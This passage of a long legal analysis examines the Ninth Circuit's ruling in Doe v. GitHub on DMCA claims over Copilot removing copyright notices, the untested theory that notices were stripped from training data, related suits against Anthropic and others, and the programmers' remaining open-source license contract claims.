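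The publishers had the better argument about identical copies, but the programmers also needed to win on removal, where the defendants had the better argument.

### What remains of the identicality requirement

The panel affirmed the dismissal without relying on the district court's rule. CCIA reports that, according to the opinion, similar works are not automatically safe from a DMCA claim, and similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. This is hard to reconcile with a strict identicality requirement, because if a merely similar work can help prove a violation, an identical copy cannot be required for every claim.

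The two approaches lead to different results for the example function. The table assumes that the plaintiff can also prove both kinds of knowledge.

| What happened to the function | District court: is the copy identical? | Ninth Circuit: did someone remove the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A person deletes the header and publishes the code unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| A person deletes the header and renames the variables | No, so the claim fails | Yes, so the claim can succeed |
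| A generator returns version (a) without the header | Yes | No, unless other facts show a removal |
| A generator returns version (b) without the header | No, so the claim fails | No, unless other facts show a removal |
| A generator writes the header and a filter deletes it | Yes, if the code is unchanged | Undecided, but the author has a good argument |

The ruling therefore helps authors whose code someone has disguised, but makes it harder for authors who find an exact copy in a generator's output. If the programmers had shown the identical copy that Tigar repeatedly asked for, they would have met his test but still lost on appeal unless they could also explain how the notice was removed.

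Similarity is useful evidence of removal when removal is the most likely explanation for it. Suppose a company's employees download the file, and a week later the company publishes the example function with the author's spelling mistakes and odd spacing, beginning with the line that came right after the header. A court could reasonably infer that somebody copied the file and deleted the header, even if the company had changed a few names.

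The same match proves much less when it comes from a language model, because a model can reproduce the lines without anyone deleting anything. The programmers described this process in their own complaint, and so supplied the innocent explanation. A future plaintiff would need facts that point to a removal, such as an engineer's account of a filter that stripped out notices, or an early version of the tool that returned the same function with its notice. A before-and-after comparison would be particularly valuable because outsiders could make it without the company's records, provided they had saved the earlier output.

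Paragraph (b)(3) might also apply if a generator learned the example function from a copy whose notice another user had deleted. The author could then argue that the generator's developer distributes a copy of the work from which CMI "has been removed". But the author would have to show that the developer knew about the removal, and a company that collects millions of repositories rarely knows the history of one function. The author might have a stronger case if the generator kept producing the function after the author notified the developer. Even then, the developer could argue that the generated text is not the copy whose notice was deleted, which is the same distinction that defeated the programmers.

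### Emmerich v. Particle

Three weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled on a different part of Section 1202. The case, *Emmerich v. Particle*, concerns NewsBreak, a service that collects local and national news in a single feed. The court held on August 27 that a web address can be CMI if it clearly conveys the kind of information the statute lists, such as the name of a work's author or owner. It sent the case back to the district court.

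The two rulings are compatible because the Fifth Circuit was deciding what counts as CMI and the Ninth Circuit what counts as removing it. They also concern different technologies. A news feed displays articles that already exist, so a court can compare its display with the original pages.

*Emmerich* could help programmers whose source files have no header. A GitHub repository's address contains the owner's account name and usually the project's name. If the account name clearly identifies the author, the address might count as CMI even though the code itself names nobody. More authors would then have CMI that a defendant could remove. The output theory would still fail in the Ninth Circuit, because a generator that never included an address or a copyright notice has not removed it.

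### Where the ruling applies and whether it could change

The opinion binds federal district courts in Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington, as well as Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. Later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit must also follow it unless a larger panel of the court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the law. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but can disagree, so an author who can sue in New York or Texas could still try the output theory there. However, many AI companies are based in California, and their terms of service often require disputes to be heard in California courts.

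The ruling applies beyond code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cited it one day later in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers in the Northern District of California. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the court to reject the publishers' DMCA claim. The publishers also want a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by copying them in training and in Claude's output. The court scheduled a hearing on both sides' motions for October 21, 2026.

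*Concord* is a useful test because it is further along than *Doe v. GitHub*. The judge in *Concord* is considering requests for summary judgment, which courts decide on evidence, so the publishers can try to prove how the songwriters' names and notices came to be missing. The programmers had only the allegations in their complaint. The Ninth Circuit's ruling would not prevent the publishers from winning on that point if they can identify a step at which Anthropic removed the information, but it is a serious obstacle if they can show only that Claude returned lyrics without it.

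The programmers had 14 days, until September 30, to ask the panel or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. There appear to be no public reports that they did. If they did not, they have until December 15, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days.

The Supreme Court accepts very few cases and favors questions on which appeals courts disagree. *Emmerich* does not create such a disagreement. The justices also often prefer to wait until a case is over, and the programmers' contract claims are still pending. If the programmers let the December deadline pass, they could still raise the DMCA question in the Supreme Court after a final judgment, because the Court can then review earlier rulings in the same case.

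## Notices stripped from training data: the question left open

To train a model on the example function, a developer first has to obtain the author's file, which has the author's notice in two comment lines at the top. If a cleaning script then deletes those lines and saves the other forty in the training set, it has taken the notice off an existing copy. The input theory bases a claim on that deletion. It fits the Ninth Circuit's reading of "remove" much better than the output theory does, because under the output theory nobody could point to a copy that had lost its notice.

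The input theory also avoids the dispute over identical copies. After the script removes the notices, the training data still contains the author's code line for line, regardless of what the model later generates. An author could therefore still have a claim under paragraph (b)(1) even if the model outputs their function with different names or never outputs it at all. Such a claim is difficult to prove because only the developer can inspect the training files, whereas anyone can prompt a generator and see its output.

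### How the programmers lost the argument

In their opening brief on appeal, the programmers did not commit to one account of how their notices disappeared. By the oral argument in February 2026, they were arguing that this happened before training. Eslinger (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI* that they urged the court to revive a claim that the companies stripped CMI from open-source code and then used the code to develop Copilot. The defendants replied that this theory was not before the court, that the programmers had no standing to raise it, and that it was moot.

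The panel declined to consider the theory because the programmers had forfeited it. They had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue a claim about inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the opinion: the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't."

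The history of the case supports the panel. In his May 2023 ruling on the license claims, Tigar noted that the programmers complained about output, not training. They then amended the complaint twice, and the main evidence they added was also about output.

Appeals courts enforce forfeiture because their job is to review what a trial judge decided, and a judge can't rule on an argument that nobody clearly made. They sometimes make an exception for a pure question of law. The input theory was a poor candidate for that exception because it depends on facts about what the companies did to their files.

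These five programmers have probably lost the chance to pursue the input theory. A trial judge can revise earlier rulings until the case ends, so the programmers could still ask for permission to plead the theory properly, but this would be the fourth version of their DMCA claim, about four years into the lawsuit. Their best chance may come from the contract claims. If those claims reach the exchange of evidence and the companies have to hand over a script that deleted license headers, the programmers would at least have a new fact to justify the request.

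Other authors are in a better position. The forfeiture ruling concerns only how these plaintiffs argued, so the opinion sets no precedent on whether stripping notices from training data violates Section 1202(b). The courts also never certified the programmers' proposed class, so the result does not bind the other authors they hoped to represent. Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source nonprofit, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is "very easy" to overread.

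### How developers prepare code for training

Before training a model on repositories, developers usually select files, discard duplicates, clean the text and convert it into numbers. Only some of these steps affect the notice on the example function.

| Step | What happens to the example function | Could it count as removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the repository | The file arrives with its header, and the LICENSE file comes with it | No |
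| Selecting files by type | The Python file stays; the LICENSE file drops out | Arguable for the license text, but the author's name is still in the header |
| Deleting duplicate files | One copy of the file stays and the others go | Unlikely, because the developer discards whole copies and edits none |
| Deleting repeated passages | A long license text that recurs in many files disappears from most of them | Yes in form, but intent would be hard to prove |
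| Deleting comments or headers | The two comment lines disappear | Yes; this is the clearest case |
| Extracting single functions | The 40 lines go into the dataset alone | Arguable; the developer had the notice and left it behind |
| Masking personal data | A placeholder replaces the name "R. Example" | Possibly, as an alteration, though the purpose is privacy |
| Tokenization | Numbers replace the text, including the header | No, because the developer can convert them back |

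Whether a developer has removed a license notice can depend on a small technical choice, such as when it filters files by type. If it downloads a whole repository and then discards the LICENSE file, it has separated the code from its notice. A developer that requests only Python files from an archive never had the LICENSE file, so it can argue, as GitHub did about Copilot's output, that it removed nothing.

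After tokenization, developers usually split the data into sequences of limited length. A function several hundred lines below the notice in its file header may end up in a different sequence, in which case the model never processes the two together. The model then has little chance to connect the author with the code, but this is weak evidence of removal because nobody has deleted the notice.

Meta has published the clearest example of a developer deleting headers from code. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for the company's first Llama models. Meta took code from a public GitHub collection and kept only projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licenses, all of which have attribution terms. It then "removed boilerplate, such as headers, with regular expressions" (text search patterns). The paper does not define "headers", but a license comment is the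 obvious kind of boilerplate at the top of a source file.

Researchers at GitHub and Microsoft also used function extraction to build *CodeSearchNet* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a research dataset of about six million functions cut out of open-source files. The extracted functions no longer have their file headers above them. But the researchers used only projects whose licenses allowed redistribution, and they supplied the license texts in separate files. A court would have trouble finding that they meant to hide anyone's authorship, but it could find that intent much more easily if they had left out the license texts.

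*Section 1202(b) and AI*, Crusey's student note in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, overstates how far effective generative AI requires the removal of CMI, at least for code. BigCode, an open research project, recorded the source repository and license of the files in its training collection, and it included repository names in some of the text used to train its StarCoder model in 2023. The project also masked names and e-mail addresses that it detected as personal data, which shows that a developer can preserve one kind of information about origin while deleting another.

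Developers do have ordinary reasons to delete license headers. A license text repeated hundreds of thousands of times takes up training time without teaching the model much about programming, and the model may start producing it where nobody wants it.

### What is known about Copilot's data

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes the data OpenAI used to train the original research version of Codex. The researchers collected 179 gigabytes of unique Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020. They removed files that seemed machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. The paper doesn't mention deleting comments or license headers.

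The Codex paper doesn't fully describe Copilot, which ran on a separate production version of Codex and handled many languages besides Python. Early Copilot once offered the text of the GPL for an empty file, which suggests that it was trained on license headers. It would not have done this if its developer had stripped every license notice from the data.

The public evidence suggests that notices were not stripped from the training data for the first version of Copilot, or at least not thoroughly. The companies may still have deleted some notices, and they may have cleaned the data for later versions after they saw license text in the output. Copilot now offers models from several companies, and outsiders do not know how most of them prepare the code they train on.

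Testing a model from outside can't show whether its developer stripped license notices from the training data. If a current model never completes a common license header, the developer may have deleted the headers before training, or it may have trained the model afterward to avoid them. Only deleting the headers removes them from the author's file.

### Showing that a removal was deliberate

Authors cannot see the training files, so most lawsuits on the input theory have depended on how much they must allege before a court lets them inspect those files. Courts usually require them to identify a method of removal and give some reason to think the developer chose it on purpose.

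Such details mattered in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over song lyrics. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the publishers' first CMI claim. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), she ruled that they had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed CMI from their works.

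A month later, the publishers amended their complaint to name two programs, Newspaper and jusText, which extract the main text from web pages and discard the rest. They alleged that Anthropic's cofounders had compared the programs on a page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. JusText kept all of this and Newspaper deleted it, which the cofounders allegedly considered "a significant improvement". Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025 (Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). At that stage, Anthropic had not disputed that the publishers had adequately alleged intentional removal.

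Judges in New York have looked for the same kind of detail. In *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, the news site alleged that OpenAI had used Newspaper and a similar program, Dragnet, to build its training sets. Judge Jed Rakoff allowed the (b)(1) claim against OpenAI to continue but dismissed the (b)(3) claim and all claims against Microsoft. In three related lawsuits by news publishers, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the (b)(1) claims against Microsoft and the *New York Times*'s (b)(1) claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025). He allowed the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting to continue theirs against OpenAI.

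In August 2026, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a claim by Austin Beaulier, a professional 3D artist, that Meta had stripped copyright information from 3D models it used to train generative AI. Beaulier had not plausibly alleged that Meta did so intentionally, the judge found, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). He gave Beaulier 21 days to amend the complaint.

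Breyer's ruling also limits how far paragraph (b)(3) supports the input theory, because that paragraph covers distribution and Beaulier had alleged only that Meta moved or used the 3D models internally. A developer that strips the notice from the example function and keeps the result on its own servers has not distributed anything, so the author is left with (b)(1). The position is different if the developer publishes its training set, because everyone who downloads it receives a copy without the notice.

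If programmers can identify the cleaning script, they should find intent easier to prove than these plaintiffs did. Newspaper removes many things from a web page, and a copyright line may just be one of them, while a search pattern written to recognize "Copyright (c)" targets only copyright notices. But if a general program deleted every repeated passage, the developer could answer that it was trying to reduce repetition and hadn't thought about notices.

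### What the developer had reason to know

The second kind of knowledge, that removing the notices would enable or conceal infringement, is harder to prove for open-source code than for lyrics or books.

In *Concord*, Lee inferred this from three allegations:

- Anthropic knew that Claude's output would contain CMI unless it removed the CMI from the training data.
- It chose the program that removed CMI more effectively.
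- Some of its cofounders knew that language models memorize much of their training data and repeat it.

Lee reasoned that, if these allegations are true, Anthropic had a reasonable basis to know that the removal would conceal its own infringement. Anthropic objected that the allegations showed at most that it wanted to remove CMI, not why. Lee was not persuaded, because the statute covers what a company had grounds to know as well as what it actually knew.

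Lee relied on an earlier ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Llama. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let a CMI claim in that case proceed on similar facts. The authors alleged that Meta knew Llama was prone to memorizing and reproducing CMI, and took steps to make this less likely. The claim failed in June because the court found fair use.

This reasoning applies only partly to Copilot. GitHub has said that it trained the tool on public repositories, so removing a header would hardly have concealed that. It could still conceal the use of a particular file. If Copilot reproduces a function without the author's name, which would have identified the source immediately, the author has to argue from similarity that the code is theirs.

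The other possibility is that the removal helps users to infringe. Programmers may have a better argument here than songwriters, because a user who receives a date parser has no reason to suspect that the code carries a license, while a user who asks for the words of a famous song usually knows that someone wrote them. In *Concord*, Lee found it unnecessary to decide whether the publishers could rely on infringement by users. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an earlier California case, book authors made that argument and lost, but Lee described their allegations as conclusory. A programmer with supporting evidence can therefore still make the argument, though it works only if the notice requirement is a condition of the license.

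A developer's wish to improve its data is no defense to the first requirement, because deleting a notice for a harmless reason can still be intentional. That reason may help with the second requirement. A developer that deleted headers only to save training time, and had no sign that the model would reproduce the code, could argue that infringement was a remote possibility. This argument is weaker now than when Codex appeared in 2021. In Ding and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, several models largely reproduced existing GitHub projects, so any developer that strips headers today has reason to expect that its model will reproduce code.

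### Injury

If a developer deletes a notice and nobody outside the company sees the shortened file, the author may not have lost anything. Two judges of the same federal court in New York disagreed about this in November 2024.

In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, two news sites claimed that OpenAI had stripped CMI from their articles for training. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit for lack of standing. She held that removing CMI without distributing the stripped articles was not a concrete injury, and she considered ChatGPT unlikely to reproduce one of the sites' articles given how much data it was trained on. Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in *The Intercept*. He accepted that the removal could injure a publisher in much the same way as copyright infringement, which does not require that the public see the copy.

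Rakoff's reasoning fits the statute better, because paragraph (b)(1) forbids the removal itself and Congress dealt with distribution separately. But a federal court needs a real injury even when a statute creates the claim, and a header missing from one of many millions of private files is a slight injury. Raw Story appealed, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists the Second Circuit argument on standing for March 18, 2026. The Second Circuit's ruling will bind the federal courts of New York, where many publishers sue.

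The programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues, 2025) also asked the Ninth Circuit to treat the loss of CMI as a concrete injury in itself. The panel gave them standing on a narrower basis, the substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. A future plaintiff in California can use the same basis for the input theory, but that makes the model's output relevant again. A programmer whose function exists in a single repository would have to show that a model is likely to repeat it. This is much easier for a programmer whose code appears in hundreds of projects, as GitHub's own study of Copilot suggests.

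### Time limits

Copyright law gives plaintiffs three years to sue after a claim arises. In the Ninth Circuit, the period generally starts when the author discovers the violation or reasonably should have discovered it.

For the original Codex, the limitations period may well be over. OpenAI collected the Python data in 2020, Copilot appeared in 2021, and the lawsuit of November 2022 publicized the companies' use of programmers' repositories for training. A court could decide that a careful author should have investigated by then, which would put the deadline in November 2025 at the latest. The author could reply that the stripping was not public, even though the training was. That reply wouldn't work for the first Llama, because Meta published a description of its data in February 2023. A claim based on that description probably expired in February 2026.

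The pending class action only partly protects other authors from missing the deadline to sue. Filing a class action normally pauses that deadline for potential class members who later sue individually, but not for those who start another class action. Defendants would also argue that the pause covers only the claims the first plaintiffs raised. The Ninth Circuit's finding that the programmers had not raised the input theory would support that argument.

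A developer that prepares new data for a new model may commit a new violation, with its own three-year limitations period. The most promising claim therefore concerns a recent model, provided the author can show that the developer used the file again.

### Anthropic's use of the GitHub ruling

Anthropic is now trying to use *Doe v. GitHub* in *Concord*, where it cited the decision to Judge Lee and offered to file a short supplemental brief. The decision gives Anthropic little help against the claim Lee allowed in October 2025, which concerns the deletion of notices from training data, because the panel refused to consider that kind of claim.

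The publishers' (b)(3) claim falls somewhere between the two. They allege that Anthropic removed the CMI from the data and then distributed the lyrics through Claude, knowing that the CMI was gone. The programmers in *Doe* did not allege an earlier removal. Anthropic can still argue that Claude's output is a new work and not the copy from which anyone removed the CMI.

Lee has since held the summary judgment hearing scheduled for October 21, which lasted all day, but there appears to be no ruling yet on the CMI claim. The reported discussion was mostly about fair use. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee seemed open to the argument that training Claude on lyrics is fair use. At a further hearing Lee was less receptive, calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining about unclear answers on the categories of output at issue,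 according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. If Lee finds the training was fair use, the CMI claim will probably fail for the same reason as in *Kadrey*, and the court may never have to decide whether cleaning a dataset counts as removal.

The same question has come up in other suits against Anthropic. In a second case, over more than 20,000 songs, the publishers added claims about torrenting, a file-sharing method often used for pirated works. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to dismiss only the claims about output and CMI. The court later dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei, its chief executive, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may amend their complaint. Another music company has since accused Anthropic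 of pirating songs and removing their CMI, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

BMG's lawsuit against Anthropic may produce the first direct answer. BMG, a music company, alleges that Anthropic removed CMI from works it had torrented. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the whole DMCA claim, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Anthropic relies on *Doe* for the part of the claim about Claude's output. For the part about training, it argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged either that Anthropic removed CMI from BMG's compositions or that it had the two kinds of knowledge. Lee is due to hear the motion on February 24, 2027.

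## Breach of contract: the claims still before the district court

Section 1202(b) forbids people to remove an author's notice, but an open-source license requires them to include it, so a generator can violate the license without removing anything. The programmers' contract claims therefore survive their defeat in the Ninth Circuit.

Two contract claims remain, both under state law. The first, against all defendants, is that Copilot and Codex return licensed code without the author's name, copyright notice and license terms. The second, against GitHub alone, is that the company sells the programmers' code although its terms of service give it no right to.

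No court has decided whether anyone broke a contract. Both claims were on hold during the appeal and still pending when the Ninth Circuit ruled. An appeals court normally returns a case seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, which here would have been October 7, 2026. The two sides would then exchange evidence and argue over whether the programmers may represent a class.

They might have to do that in a different court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California could hear the state claims because they accompanied a federal claim, which is now gone. Tigar may keep the contract claims or dismiss them, in which case federal law would give the programmers at least 30 days to refile in a California court. He has reason to keep the case because he has managed it for four years. The programmers may have a separate right to stay, since federal courts can hear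 large class actions between citizens of different states.

### Conditions and covenants

If an author writes, "You may copy this function if you keep my name on it," keeping the name is a condition. Anyone who copies the function without the name has no permission and so infringes copyright. If the author instead writes, "You may copy this function, and you agree to send me a postcard," the promise to send a postcard is a covenant. A user who forgets to send it still had permission to copy, so the author can sue only for breach of contract.

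The leading case on open-source licenses is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that published its code under the Artistic License, which let people copy and change the files "provided that" they kept certain notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial program without the authors' names or the copyright notices. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a promise. The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that the terms were conditions because the license described them that way and because "provided that" usually creates a condition under California law. The court also recognized that authors who charge nothing for their code may have an economic interest in credit, because it brings them users and contributors.

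The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and took this one because the lawsuit included a patent dispute. It applied Ninth Circuit law, but its reading of that law doesn't bind courts in California.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit added a second requirement. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* while its user was away. The game's terms forbade such programs, and Blizzard, the game's publisher, argued that players who used them infringed its copyright. The court held that the ban was a covenant. Breaking a license term is infringement only if the user exceeds the license's scope in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and cheating at a game involves neither. Without this requirement, a software company could make any conduct it disliked copyright infringement by forbidding it in the license.

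The MIT License passes both parts of the test fairly easily. It grants permission "subject to the following conditions", and the notice requirement comes next. A programmer who copies the example function without the notice exceeds that permission, and copying is one of the author's exclusive rights. The best counterargument is that the notice "shall be included", which reads like an instruction to someone who already has permission. Courts dislike reading conditions into a contract unless the language is plain, but introducing the requirement with the word "conditions" is about as plain as a license can be.

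The argument that the license's terms are conditions is even stronger for version 2.0 of the GPL. It lets people distribute copies "provided that" they publish a copyright notice on each one, and uses the same phrase for modified versions. It also forbids copying and distribution except on its terms, and automatically ends the user's rights after a violation. Version 3.0 has similar wording, but gives a first-time violator 30 days after receiving notice to fix the problem and keep the license.

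### The June 2024 ruling

OpenAI relied on *Jacobsen* when it asked Tigar to dismiss the programmers' first contract claim. It argued that if the attribution terms are conditions, breaking them is a matter for copyright law and a contract claim must fail. If that argument had succeeded, the programmers would have had no infringement claim to fall back on, because they had not brought one.

Tigar wrote that OpenAI was "likely correct" that the terms are conditions, and said that the licenses closely resembled the one in *Jacobsen*. But he held that when someone breaks a license condition, the author may choose to sue for either infringement or breach of contract. He relied mostly on two copyright treatises and on earlier decisions that describe infringement as a claim an owner "can" or "could elect to" pursue.

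This is a sensible reading of *Jacobsen*, which decided that an infringement claim was available and did not need to decide whether a contract claim was too. But the authorities are weaker than they look, because several establish only that the owner may sue for infringement. That leaves open whether the license also contains a promise that the owner could sue on. A pure condition doesn't contain one. If a theater admits people on condition that they wear a tie, someone without a tie can be turned away but has not broken a promise. The programmers therefore need to show that attribution is both a limit on the permission and something the user agreed to do. The wording of the licenses allows this, since "shall be included" in the MIT License is the language of an obligation.

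In the Ninth Circuit's later opinion, Miller also uses the word "conditions", describing attribution as one of the most common conditions in open-source licenses. This was background to a different question, so it doesn't settle the matter, but defendants in a future infringement suit would find it awkward to argue that attribution isn't a condition.

### Whether the companies accepted the licenses

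A contract claim in California requires a contract, the plaintiff's performance, the defendant's breach, and resulting harm. Performance is simple to show here because the plaintiff, who wrote the code, has already given permission to use it. The existence of a contract may be the hardest element to prove.

In its motion, OpenAI objected that the complaint never explained how the company and the programmers had entered into any contract. Tigar declined to go into this because he had already found the claim adequate in May 2023. But his earlier ruling dealt mainly with whether the programmers had identified the duties that the companies allegedly broke. It did not explain how the companies had agreed to those duties. (The programmers had also apparently forgotten to attach the licenses to their last complaint, so Tigar took the texts from earlier filings.)

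Users don't sign open-source licenses. Under GPL 2.0, they don't have to accept the license, but nothing else permits them to modify or distribute the program, so by doing either "you indicate your acceptance of this License". The MIT License has no such clause and gives permission to anyone who obtains a copy. Courts can still infer a contract from a person's conduct if the person knew or should have known of the terms and acted in a way that showed agreement.

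It should not be difficult to prove that GitHub and OpenAI knew public code came with license terms. GitHub displays licenses on its repository pages and gives users a menu from which to choose one, and OpenAI has published some of its own software under the MIT License. It is less clear that either company knew the terms of a particular file among tens of millions. An author could argue that a company is still bound by a license even if it collected too many to read.

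Agreement is harder to establish. A company that relies on fair use has decided that it needs no permission, so it has no reason to accept a license. When Copilot appeared in 2021, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said publicly that training on public data is fair use. He did not say that GitHub was using the code under its authors' licenses.

The defendant in *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), by contrast, had said publicly that it used the plaintiff's software under the GPL. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, under either the GPL or a paid license. Hancom, a South Korean software company, allegedly built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or releasing the source code. A judge in the Northern District of California found that the allegations, including Hancom's public statement, were enough to show a contract. That statement made it hard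 for Hancom to deny accepting the license, and the programmers in *Doe* have no comparable statement from GitHub or OpenAI.

The plaintiffs could rely on an older principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under it, someone who treats offered property as their own is bound by the offer's terms unless they are manifestly unreasonable. If the taking was wrongful, the owner can choose to treat it as acceptance. The rule was written with physical goods in mind, and a California court might not extend it to code. If the court did, a company could not escape a contract by insisting that it had infringed copyright instead.

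This argument fits the output better than the training. A company may honestly believe that fair use covers training, and some judges have agreed. It has a weaker basis for believing that fair use covers output that gives a customer forty lines of someone's function, since the license is then the only obvious source of permission.

When Copilot launched, GitHub could say that it didn't know which suggestions matched an existing file. If the code referencing feature now shows a function with the words "MIT License", GitHub can't easily claim that it had no notice of the terms. The feature does help GitHub on attribution, since a user who receives a link to the original file at least has a way to find the author.

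National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* warns that Copilot's customers may arguably be liable for breach of contract too if the code they receive doesn't comply with its license. That is possible, but a customer who never saw the license is unlikely to have agreed to it. The code's author would have a simpler claim for infringement, which doesn't require the customer to know that the code belonged to anyone.

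### Whether a suggestion triggers the duty

The licenses require attribution when someone copies or distributes the code, so the programmers must show that a suggestion copies all or part of their code and, in most cases, that the company distributed it.

The defendants will probably quote the Ninth Circuit's holding that Copilot creates "new works" to argue that it doesn't redistribute anybody's code. To redistribute something normally means to receive it and then pass it on. GitHub received the author's file, but it sends the customer text that a model has just generated.

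But the panel had to decide only whether Copilot had removed a notice, not whether the output reproduced the author's code. Version (a) is still a copy of the function. The MIT License requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions" and makes no exception based on how a copy is produced.

The wording of the other licenses gives the companies a slightly stronger argument. The BSD license requires people who redistribute source code to "retain" the notice, and a company could argue that it can't retain a notice the generated text never had. That reading seems strained, because the notice was on the code when the company received it, and the clause is evidently meant to ensure that the next person receives it too. The problem doesn't arise under GPL 2.0, which requires a distributor to publish an appropriate notice on every copy.

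Distribution should be easier to prove. Copilot sends the text from a server to a customer's editor, where the customer can save it, and courts generally treat delivering a file electronically as distribution.

A more practical problem with the evidence is that the programmers ran their tests themselves, so the people who received the code without its notice were its authors. The defendants could argue that authors aren't harmed by receiving their own work, and that a public license doesn't govern what a company sends to the copyright owner. Tigar rejected a similar objection in January 2024, but a jury might still want evidence of a suggestion that reached someone else. GitHub may have records of past suggestions, or at least of those its referencing feature matched to public files, which is one reason the exchange of evidence matters so much to this claim.

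Training could support a separate contract claim, though the programmers have not made one. It would probably work only for the MIT License, because the notice terms of the other licenses don't plainly cover internal copies. An author would have to show a stripped copy, as under the input theory, but not that the company acted intentionally or had reason to expect infringement. California allows four years to sue on a written contract, one year more than copyright law allows. That may still be too short for claims over the data OpenAI collected for Codex in 2020.

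### OpenAI's responsibility for Copilot

GitHub sells Copilot, so OpenAI argued that any breach through Copilot was GitHub's alone. The programmers replied that the two companies ran the product as a joint venture, a business in which each participant can be liable for what the other does.

A joint venture requires the participants to intend a partnership, have a common interest in the business, agree to share profits and losses, and have equal authority to control it. OpenAI disputed that it had equal control, pointing out that GitHub alone had released the features that change Copilot's output, such as the duplicate filter. Tigar let the claim proceed because the complaint alleged that Copilot needed Codex to function and that OpenAI had described building and launching it "in partnership with GitHub".

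These allegations were probably enough for a complaint, but they won't be enough at trial. Copilot needed Codex, but a company can depend on a supplier without being its partner, as a car company depends on the firm that makes its engines. The allegation about money is also indirect. In a footnote, Tigar based the agreement to share profits and losses on a paragraph of the DMCA claim, which lists Copilot subscriptions and other products as sources of the defendants' profits. The paragraph doesn't describe how the companies divided the money or who would bear a loss.

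The Ninth Circuit's opinion describes Copilot as "jointly developed" by GitHub and OpenAI. The phrase favors the programmers, but the panel took its facts from the complaint, and two companies can develop a product together without sharing control of the business that sells it. The contracts between the companies would be much better evidence of shared control.

OpenAI could still be liable for its own conduct. It released Codex as a separate product, and if Codex returned a programmer's function without its notice, OpenAI was the distributor. The programmers would need evidence of Codex's output, though, because a suggestion from Copilot can't prove what Codex returned.

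Microsoft's position has received less attention because Microsoft did not ask the court to dismiss this claim. Owning GitHub doesn't by itself make Microsoft a party to GitHub's contracts. The programmers would have to connect Microsoft to the breach in some other way, for example through its own part in running or selling Copilot.

### GitHub's own terms of service

GitHub could answer the first claim by relying on its terms of service. Anyone who uploads code to the site agrees to those terms, which give GitHub a license separate from the code's open-source license. If the terms already permit what Copilot does, GitHub doesn't need the MIT License or the GPL and never had to accept their conditions.

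GitHub's terms give it a respectable argument that it may train on users' code. They let it copy users' content to its database, "parse it into a search index or otherwise analyze it" on its servers, and do what is necessary to provide and improve the service. The definition of the service includes GitHub's software and other products, and training a model can be described as analysis. The programmers can reply that a user who agreed to this before 2021 was thinking of search and backups, and that a product sold separately for a monthly fee isn't an improvement to the site where people store their code. Both readings are plausible, and California courts tend to resolve an ambiguity in a standard form against the company that wrote it, which would help the programmers.

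Under GitHub's terms, users keep their moral rights, including the right of attribution, but agree not to assert them against GitHub to the extent that it needs to use the content under its license. This lets GitHub show a few lines of code in search results without the author's name. The waiver helps GitHub defend Copilot only if the license covers sending the code to customers.

GitHub's argument is much weaker when code leaves its service. The terms allow GitHub to share content with other users but not to distribute it outside the service, and other users may reproduce public code "solely on GitHub". A Copilot customer wants to put the code in a program that will run somewhere else. GitHub therefore has little basis for saying that its terms permit the customer's use, and an author can argue that they don't permit Copilot to supply code for it either.

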